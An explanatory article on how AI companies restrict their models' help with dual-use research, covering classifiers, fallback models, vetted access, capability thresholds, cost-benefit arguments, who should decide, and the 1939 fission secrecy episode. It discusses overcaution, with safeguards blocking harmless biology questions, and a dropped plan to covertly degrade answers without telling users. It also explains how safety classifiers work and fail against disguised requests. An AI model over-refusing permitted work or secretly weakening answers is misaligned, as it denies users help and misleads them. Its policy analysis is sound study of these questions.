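# Restricting AI help with sensitive research: who decides, and what it costs open science

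## What restricting AI help with research involves

AI companies limit how much their models will help with some kinds of research, mainly in biology, chemistry, medicine and AI development. A restriction is anything a provider does to block, weaken or ration a model's help with a topic. Restrictions range in severity from having a model decline a single question to never releasing a model to the public.

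The US company Anthropic restricts its Claude models' help with biology to different degrees, depending on the request. Claude Fable 5, which opened to the public in June 2026, will help someone read the results of a blood test. If a student asks it a detailed virology question, the system passes the question to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker in biology, and that model answers instead. A chemist who wants Anthropic's strongest model to help design a drug molecule must first apply to the company and pass a check. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these rules applied in August 2026; the rules two months earlier were different.

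Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, according to its November 2026 product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted organisations. A chemist who passes the check gets the same underlying model with fewer blocks.

This sorting exists because much of biology is dual-use research, meaning its results or methods can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either project can look much like one from someone with worse intentions, and Anthropic says that sophisticated actors exploit this similarity.

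The companies say they want to prevent uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other available means. A fact that any textbook contains therefore gives hardly any uplift, however alarming it sounds.

Biology is the main case, but Anthropic also limits help with frontier AI development, the work of building the most capable AI models, including training pipelines and chip design. Biological design tools raise separate questions. These are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Most of the measures below fail for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

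### The forms a restriction takes

The forms run roughly from light to heavy, though the order isn't perfect.

The lightest safeguard is a trained refusal. During training, the developer shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and rewards it for declining. The model then needs no separate system to block requests, but this training is easy to get around. It stops fewer determined users than any other safeguard, though none stops them all. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of tests in which a Claude model with only this kind of training blocked 14% of requests that the researchers had disguised to get past it.

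A safety classifier is a second, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The simplest safeguard blocks whatever the classifier flags. It can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let through a request it should have blocked (a false negative). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Fallback means handing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This leaves the user better off than a plain block does, but the user still loses the difference in capability between the two models, which may be small or large. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of scientific research tasks that AI agents carry out at a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For protein design, Anthropic reports only the Mythos score, 85.1%, because Fable's safeguards intervene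 in such tasks. The average loss across a mixed set of science tasks can therefore be under one percentage point, while a laboratory that does only protein design loses the stronger model altogether.

In covert weakening, the provider deliberately makes the model's answers worse without telling the user. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would do this for requests about frontier AI development, then dropped the plan the next day after protests, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts. Users can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so they may not know to go elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

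Companies can also close an account, which ends the user's access to help on every topic, including those that raised no concern. This depends on a person or system reviewing conversations afterwards. For purposes like this, Anthropic runs slower, more accurate monitors on past conversations, and it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can run them.

Withholding a model from general release is an even heavier restriction. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because its abilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work.

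The last measure is filtering hazardous documents out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge in them. OpenAI has done some of this, including for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The resulting gap in the model's knowledge affects every user, vetted or not. It also remains when someone downloads the model, which is true of almost none of the other measures. The filter may also remove knowledge that harmless biology needs.

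Companies can combine any of these restrictions with vetted access, often called trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity, institution and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, and OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

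### How a company builds a classifier

Day to day, AI companies restrict help with research mainly through classifiers, and Anthropic has published more than its rivals about how it makes them. Its method has five steps, and people make important choices at nearly all of them.

Restricting AI help with research begins with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. (The company also uses that word for a different document, its statement of how Claude should behave.) The rules list both allowed and forbidden uses. The chemical-weapons constitution of Sharma and colleagues, for example, allows listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Spelling out what is allowed was essential for limiting needless refusals. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three groups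 of uses for the classifiers the company put into service in May 2025: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that "could be permissible" but also bear on the weapons it feared. Most of the professional research that scientists complain about losing help with falls into this last group.

Next, the researchers use a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. It writes requests covering every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Further passes translate and paraphrase these examples and add attempts to disguise the requests. The researchers also mix in a large pool of harmless material so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like. Sharma and colleagues got this material from outside contractors rather than customer traffic. That protects customers' privacy, but the questions the classifier learns to treat as normal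 may not match those that working biologists ask.

The researchers then take an existing language model and train it further on the labelled examples until it gives each text a score for harm. The 2025 system had two such classifiers, one that scored the request and one that scored the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a set level. The system couldn't take back words already on the user's screen. It also didn't resume a stopped answer, so one mistakenly high score was enough to end a harmless reply.

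Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this design's two separate classifiers with one that processes the request and answer together, since a harmful answer in coded language may look innocent on its own. They also added a linear probe, a detector that takes very little compute because it uses the internal activations the main model already computes as it writes. The probe calculates p = σ(W·ψ + b), where ψ is those activations, W and b are learned weights, and σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. In their worked example, which uses an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. To deal with the spurious spikes, they trained the probe on an average of its raw scores over 16 tokens.

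In the finished system, the probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A flag from the probe alone therefore doesn't block anyone, so the probe can flag far more conversations than users would otherwise tolerate.

Someone has to choose the cut-off score above which the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs and kept the one that caught the most disguised harmful requests within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives in longer conversations and at most 5% in single-question ones. The researchers therefore decided how many harmless users the system could turn away before they chose the cut-offs, and no experiment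 can settle what that number should be.

The last step is the safety margin. A company that doesn't trust its classifier near the boundary can move the boundary outwards, so that the system also blocks requests that are very likely harmless. Fable 5 launched with a margin so wide that it covered almost all of biology, and in its first week even "What is protein?" set off a fallback. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but a margin remained. Anthropic took the same approach to cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, and wrote that its classifiers in that area would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of an abundance of caution".

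### What the classifiers cost

Restricting AI help leads to more refusals and takes extra computing power, but both drawbacks have shrunk considerably. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first gave outside testers was hard to break, but it was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 conversations) and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of disguised requests, most of which the unguarded model had let through.

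The false-positive rate depends on how much the rules cover. When the same team applied its improved method to a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate on live traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the figure for chemical weapons alone.

The 2026 system refused 0.05% of live traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computing cost at roughly 1% and calls the change in refusals an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

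| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (earlier generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation: separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 87% figure compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the earlier-generation system the team ran for comparison refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.38% also came from a small sample under a different set of rules, while the 0.05% came from a month of traffic in December 2025. The redesign clearly made the safeguard much cheaper to run and, in testing, harder to defeat, but it did much less to reduce refusals of harmless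 users.

A bigger problem with using these rates to measure the harm to science is that they are shares of all traffic, and most people who use a chatbot never ask about pathogens or reagents. Suppose that one request in a hundred concerned biology or chemistry and that every block fell on those requests. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that 5% of scientific requests were blocked. The true proportions aren't public, but the papers suggest that blocks fall disproportionately on scientific requests. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

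The low rates don't carry over to every product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards, which cover cybersecurity as well as biology, triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session contains many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the per-request rates. Still, the same company, using the same general method, produced a far more intrusive safeguard because it chose broader rules and a wider margin.

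### When a restriction switches on

Companies have said they will add stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic introduced the idea in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as a series of if-then commitments, each requiring a specific protection if a model has a given capability. The policy grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

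The most important threshold for biology is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses it requires ASL-3 protection. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was comfortably below the threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons, so the company decided in advance to protect the next model. Opus 4 then did clearly better on such tests, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, but kept the right to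 remove the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

ASL-3 includes measures to protect the model's parameters against theft and measures to prevent misuse. The misuse measures rely mainly on classifiers, supported by monitoring and rewards for people who report weaknesses, with exemptions for vetted users. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were meant to block long, many-step assistance, not single facts that anyone can look up, although Anthropic admitted that they often blocked those too.

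Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied the label to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also as a precaution and without firm proof that the model met the threshold. Its safeguards have two stages as well, but Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology at all, while theirs checks for signs of an attempt to get round the safeguards.

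It has often been unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold for restrictions. In February 2026, introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies could in principle settle the matter, but they take so long that stronger models are out before the results arrive. Anthropic has since reworded its thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists CB-1, for help to people with basic training, and CB-2, for novel weapons. According to that summary, Mythos Preview had "likely" crossed CB-1. Companies have mostly turned restrictions on because they couldn't exclude a danger, and anyone judging whether the restrictions are justified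 faces the same uncertainty.

### Company policy, law and the possible deciders

Nearly all restrictions on AI help with research so far are company policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and the 2026 version made it more so, with public goals that the company grades itself on "rather than being hard commitments". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require developers of the most capable models to write and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A company therefore has to explain how it handles biological danger, but it still chooses whether the stronger or the weaker model answers a virology student's question. Governments can also restrict access directly. US export controls interrupted access to Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, and Anthropic restored it for a set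 of US organisations only after the government approved.

Companies hold the decision now largely because they run the models. Others could take a share of it, and several already decide comparable questions about laboratory work:

| Possible decider | What it can control | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | What its own models answer, and for whom | Other companies' models, and open-weight models once people have downloaded them |
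| Government | Legal duties on companies, exports, criminal penalties | National borders |
| Research funder | Conditions on grants | Work that someone else pays for |
| University or biosafety committee | Which experiments go ahead in its own laboratories | People outside the institution |
| Scientific community | Professional norms, what journals publish, voluntary pauses | Anyone who ignores the norms |

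These roles already overlap a little. OpenAI looks at an institution's biosafety and security controls before it loosens the safeguards for that institution's researchers, so the work of a university's safety officers affects the company's decision. A scientist without such an institution has nothing comparable to show the company.

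## The arguments for restriction and over who should decide

The main argument for restricting AI help with research compares expected costs. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Misuse of some research could be catastrophic, even if it is very rare.
2. AI help adds to what a misuser could get by other means.
3. Blocking that help costs less than the harm it avoids.
4. AI companies should therefore block it.

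The premises can be true of one kind of request but not another, so they may justify restricting work that makes viruses more contagious without justifying restrictions on all of protein chemistry.

### How large the danger is, and how much AI adds

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society. They want tests of AI models to concentrate on the few areas where an accident or deliberate misuse could start a human pandemic, or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants, that people would have little chance of stopping. The same reasoning favours narrow restrictions over broad ones.

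Hazards that sound alike can differ in scale. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) compare a newly found botulinum toxin with a smallpox virus altered to escape the vaccine. They think the toxin might make a new terror weapon but not cause a global catastrophe, because past weapons programmes found even very lethal toxins hard to distribute, whereas the altered virus could threaten civilisation. A rule that blocks AI help with both needs a separate justification for each.

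Nobody has a reliable probability for either. Lewis and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more damage than overestimating it. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, is more guarded about the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a grave danger before they have proof of it. Salloch warns that applying the principle rigidly and on its own favours restriction over a careful look at the evidence, and argues that it works better alongside a cost-benefit analysis. This is a fair warning for AI companies, because caution can also lead to deaths when it blocks work on a vaccine.

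Whether AI help adds anything depends on what the misuser could do without it. Lewis and colleagues count information as high-risk only if it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. A dangerous project often needs several pieces of knowledge, and they think the hardest piece to find creates the most danger because it removes the biggest obstacle. That piece may be practical laboratory skill, which is hard to put into words. By this test, a restriction achieves the most when it blocks help with the hardest step.

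How much AI helps also depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack the skill to carry out the physical work. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool their skills. States gain less relative to what they already have, though a small gain could still matter in a well-equipped programme. The paper concludes that AI does help, but mainly with tasks done at a computer rather than at the laboratory bench.

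Pannu and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI researchers and policymakers hadn't agreed on which abilities matter most, and Chan and colleagues reported the same lack of agreement in 2026. Companies have therefore been setting restrictions for two years without a shared account of their purpose.

### What the blocks cost

The third premise is the hardest to test, because misuse is so rare that most of the people blocked by even an accurate safety classifier are harmless. In an example with invented numbers, a company receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the rest. On average, it blocks 9.5 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, or about 5,300 harmless requests for each malicious one.

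The classifier may still be worth using despite that ratio. Let H be the expected harm from answering one malicious request, and C the cost of blocking one harmless request. The blocks are worth their cost if 9.5 × H is greater than 50,000 × C, so H must be more than about 5,300 times C. The table shows this threshold for three values of C. The last column assumes that the only harm is a pandemic costing $10 trillion, and gives how likely each answer to a malicious request would have to be to cause one. These figures are illustrative too.

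| Cost of one harmless block (C) | Total cost of 50,000 blocks | Break-even harm per malicious answer (H) | Break-even chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (the user rephrases the question) | $50,000 | $5,300 | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| $100 (the user loses an afternoon) | $5 million | $530,000 | 1 in 19 million |
| $10,000 (the user drops a line of research) | $500 million | $53 million | 1 in 190,000 |

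Someone who puts the chance at one in a million should support the blocks in the first two rows and oppose them in the third. Two people who agree on every measured property of a classifier can still disagree about whether to use it, because they weigh the two kinds of error differently.

The result is also sensitive to numbers that nobody outside the companies knows. With 1,000 malicious requests instead of 10, the ratio falls to about 53 to one. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model lowers C. If a blocked misuser can turn to an open-weight model of similar ability, H shrinks towards zero while the burden on harmless users remains.

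This argument can make almost any restriction look worthwhile, including a ban on biology questions, if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. One safeguard is to weigh the benefits and harms of each increase in strictness separately. Suppose the company in the example widens its safety margin, so that the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. It now stops 0.4 more malicious requests and 150,000 more harmless ones, which is 375,000 harmless requests for each additional malicious one. The wider margin could be a mistake even if the original classifier is well worth using.

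Some of the harmless requests may involve research that could help prevent catastrophes. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that AI is the only feasible way to make science productive enough to deal with problems such as antimicrobial resistance and future pandemics. That is a strong claim, but even if AI is just one useful way to address these problems, losing some of this research could lead to the same kind of harm as the attacks that restrictions prevent.

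The botulinum case shows how this can happen without AI. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also severely limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to find out how dangerous the toxin was.

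### Information hazards and open science

The debate over restriction raises an older question about whether true information can be too dangerous to share. The field's standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

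Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can create such a risk. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even one that is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has to work out which of many options would be effective. An AI model could pose all of these risks. Blocking detailed instructions addresses data hazards but does little to stop a model from ranking the published options.

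*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that even citing hazardous information that is already public makes the danger slightly worse, and that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a dangerous technique.

Attempts to hide information can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. More seriously, Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. AI companies face a tradeoff as a result, because a classifier that blocks only dangerous questions hints to curious users which questions those are. Blocking a wider range of questions reveals less but stops far more legitimate work.

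Bostrom says the best response to hazardous information is often to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers too and the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh the risk. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets is the main source of power for many of the people who guard them. One argument for complete openness itself rests on an information hazard, because the norm of telling the truth may not survive if people allow convenient exceptions to it.

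The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of that norm in science in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four principles that scientists feel bound by. The one most relevant to secrecy is "communism", by which Merton means common ownership. He argues that findings come from collaboration, so they belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Merton calls secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". Scientists admired Henry Cavendish's talent, for example, but disapproved of his keeping important discoveries to himself.

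This norm applies only loosely to AI restrictions, because a scientist can still read a published paper when a model declines to explain its method. The better objection comes from another of Merton's principles, universalism, which holds that science should judge claims and people by impersonal standards. Merton writes that "free access to scientific pursuits is a functional imperative" and that keeping people out for any reason except lack of competence holds back knowledge. If AI models become basic research equipment, a rule that gives the best ones only to approved institutions comes close to the exclusion Merton objected to. King, who is enthusiastic about automated science, warns that it could "concentrate scientific power".

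Salloch accepts that freedom of research has value, but thinks the argument that it is good for its own sake fails when the risk is mass casualties. The practical case for openness is also limited, because scientists can often confirm a result without publishing every dangerous detail. Openness therefore works better as a default that restrictions must justify overriding than as a reason to reject every restriction.

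### The case for resilience

Restricting models is one way to reduce the harm from misuse. Another is to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack, whatever tools the attacker used. In biology this includes disease surveillance, faster vaccines and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping those models away from dangerous people. *AI as Normal Technology* also argues for resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk, and says that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI develops like earlier technologies.

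In the cost argument, resilience reduces H for every malicious request, including those that a classifier misses and those sent to another company's model. It also helps against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, and it doesn't deny any student an answer. Restrictions can hinder resilience, since vaccine and disease surveillance research involves many of the same pathogens and methods that classifiers screen for.

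But resilience takes time and depends on defences that have weaknesses. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard, because that is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. But much of today's screening looks for similarity to known hazards, and AI can design working sequences that look very different. Pannu and colleagues consider mandatory screening critical but insufficient, because people in countries that don't enforce it could still use a published design. Both groups favour several layers of defence. With resilience, a missed request doesn't have to lead to disaster, which is a reason to accept a less strict classifier but not yet a reason to go without one.

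### Why it matters how many people can decide

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a simple model to show that the number of people who can act independently affects the outcome, even if everyone involved wants the best for the public.

Several agents each decide whether to take an action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The action's true value to the world is V, which may be negative. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, a single agent takes it with probability 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. With N agents whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − F(−V)^N.

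Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The most optimistic agent effectively decides for everyone, which the authors call the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

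AI companies that sell similar models are in this position. If four of them decide separately whether to help with a harmful kind of experiment, a user needs only one to agree, so the other three achieve little by refusing.

The curse reverses when any one agent can block an action instead of starting it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member's veto can stop a resolution that all the others support. The mathematics is the same with the sign changed, so the most pessimistic agent decides. If a useful project has a value of +1 and needs the consent of four independent bodies, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again about 50%. A scientist who needs approval from a university, a funder, a government and an AI company faces this problem. So does everyone who depends on a model that only one company can offer, if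 that company is unusually fearful.

One proposed remedy is for people in such situations to become less willing to act, or to block, on their own judgment. They could share their information, hold a majority vote or defer to an institution with authority over the question. They could also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. If the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in the estimates do, two people get the best results by acting only on estimates above 0.54, and four people only on estimates above 1.

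The authors concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and that their principle might have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. They also argue that earlier scholars may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, treats this concession as the central point and defends acting alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly assume the curse applies to all agents, when those who allow for their own fallibility suffer less from it.

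The model also assumes that each agent's errors are independent. AI companies read the same studies and consult many of the same experts, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. That weakens the curse in both directions, but it also makes agreement between companies less reassuring.

### Companies, states and scientists as deciders

A good decision-maker would understand the research, act quickly, have little to gain from the decision, be accountable to the people affected, and have authority wherever the danger is. None of the main candidates does well on all five criteria.

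| | AI company | State | Scientific self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its models; needs outside help with much of the biology | Has intelligence on real threats; needs outside help with the science | Knows the research; knows less about who might misuse it |
| Speed | Can change a classifier in weeks | Slow to pass laws, though orders can take effect at once | Quick for one committee, slow for a whole profession |
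| Conflict of interest | Earns money from access and fears a scandal | May favour secrecy or its own industry and military | Gains from fewer limits on its own work |
| Accountability | To owners, customers and courts | To voters, legislatures and courts | To colleagues, institutions and funders |
| Reach across borders | Wherever it offers its own models | Mostly its own territory and exports | International, but only among those who accept the rules |

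The best argument for leaving the decision with companies is that only they can act at the moment someone sends a request. They can also correct mistakes quickly, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards within about two months. But the company also chooses how to weigh harm from misuse (H) against lost research (C), although the public bears most of the former and scientists most of the latter. Its own interests may lead it to sell too much access or, since one attack linked to its model could ruin it, to block too much.

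Some people in the AI industry recognise the problem with letting companies decide. Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican in 2026 that every frontier laboratory has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions. Outside critics go further. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decision-making "in an engineering elite". In a 2023 statement described in *Future Shock*, Timnit Gebru and three other AI researchers warned against leaving decisions to the industry or to academics who are "financially beholden" to it. The warning about academics implies that a company can't make its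 decisions independent just by hiring biologists as advisers.

A state can represent people who never use the product, and it can bind every company in its territory, so one permissive firm can't undermine the restrictions adopted by the rest. But Salloch sees government regulation as a significant threat to academic freedom. Officials also face the problem, described in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, that it is hard to tell how someone might misuse a piece of science without extraordinary insight into that person's plans.

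A state's authority also mostly ends at its borders, which pandemics can cross. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the country most favourable to an activity is the most likely to allow it. No international body has filled the gap. *Antipodal Biosecurity?* finds that the World Health Organization has followed its member states on dual-use research and lacks the resources and will to govern it. *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries* (Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker, 2024) argues that many people from outside virology and outside the United States should help shape American rules. One could reasonably ask the same of AI companies and their home governments.

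The argument for letting scientists govern themselves is that they can tell a routine experiment from an alarming one and have the most reason to protect free inquiry. Bostrom gives the main objection, which is that scholars are very likely to think their own field deserves support, so less prejudiced outsiders should take part. The profession was also slow to take up the problem. In a survey described in *One Study, Two Paths*, only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that responded had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and one editor had reviewed such manuscripts without ever having heard the term. The survey is well over a decade old, so it doesn't show what journals do now.

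In Germany, the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, recommended a national law on dual-use research, while the National Academy of Sciences and the German Research Foundation preferred self-control, partly through the committees that already review research on human subjects. Salloch doubts that those committees are suited to the task, because their usual members, who include a judge, a medical ethicist and three clinicians, know how to protect patients in a trial but have no special knowledge of weapons or terrorism. Salloch concludes that security is not a matter for the scientific community alone and that Germany needs both professional self-control and legal oversight.

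*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* describes how such a mixture could work. Local committees would give low-risk projects a quick review and dangerous ones a thorough review, and a national panel would advise on the hardest cases. For AI, a similar division would let scientists and security experts say which kinds of help are hazardous, while the company built and ran the classifier. How many harmless requests are worth blocking to stop one malicious request is a question of values, so it would belong with a body that answers to both scientists and the public. That body would need to decide by majority or hear appeals, because if every participant had a veto, the most fearful one would set the rules for everybody.

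## Earlier restrictions on physics, cryptography and pathogen research

Scientists and governments tried to keep dangerous research from people who might misuse it long before AI models existed. The best-documented attempts concern nuclear fission, encryption and influenza. Most of them restricted publication rather than an assistant's help, so they are only a partial guide to AI.

### Nuclear fission

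In February 1939, just after scientists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilard suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing on whether each split releases more neutrons. If it did, a chain reaction might follow, and he feared what certain governments would do with it.

Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. Szilard had no job and no authority, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the idea with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. AI companies take Szilard's approach when they turn on safeguards because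 they can't rule out a danger.

By the end of March, Szilard had won over most of the people whose support he needed. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but agreed to go along with a majority of the Columbia group. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it would work.

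Joliot's group refused to join the plan. It had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and a press report had wrongly suggested that Americans had announced this earlier. The group also believed in open science, needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power, and doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. As far as it knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. In April the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. The plan needed everyone's consent, so one laboratory could end it, a situation much like the unilateralist's curse.

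After war broke out in September 1939, European scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly carried on, and the US government declined to intervene. An admiral suggested in April 1940 that the scientists censor themselves. Some already had. In February, Szilard had asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold a paper on nuclear reactors, explaining in a letter to its editor (Szilard, 1940) that this was "a matter of courtesy" to Washington. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. But in June the same journal published a finding that pointed towards plutonium, because the physicists who made it hadn't noticed the connection with fission.

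The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a review through the National Research Council, a scientific body outside the government. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project, editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing to Breit, who circulated them to a small committee and told the editors what it had decided. The arrangement was voluntary and was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most of the physicists were doing war work and had little to submit.

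Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed, partly because France was falling to the German army. He also worked through journal editors, whom every author needed, and promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Szilard had also noticed that physicists could lose credit by withholding papers, and had proposed paying young physicists for the publications they gave up.

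The carbon measurement is the best evidence that this secrecy made a difference. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secret was this valuable only because the Germans had made an error, which the Americans couldn't have counted on.

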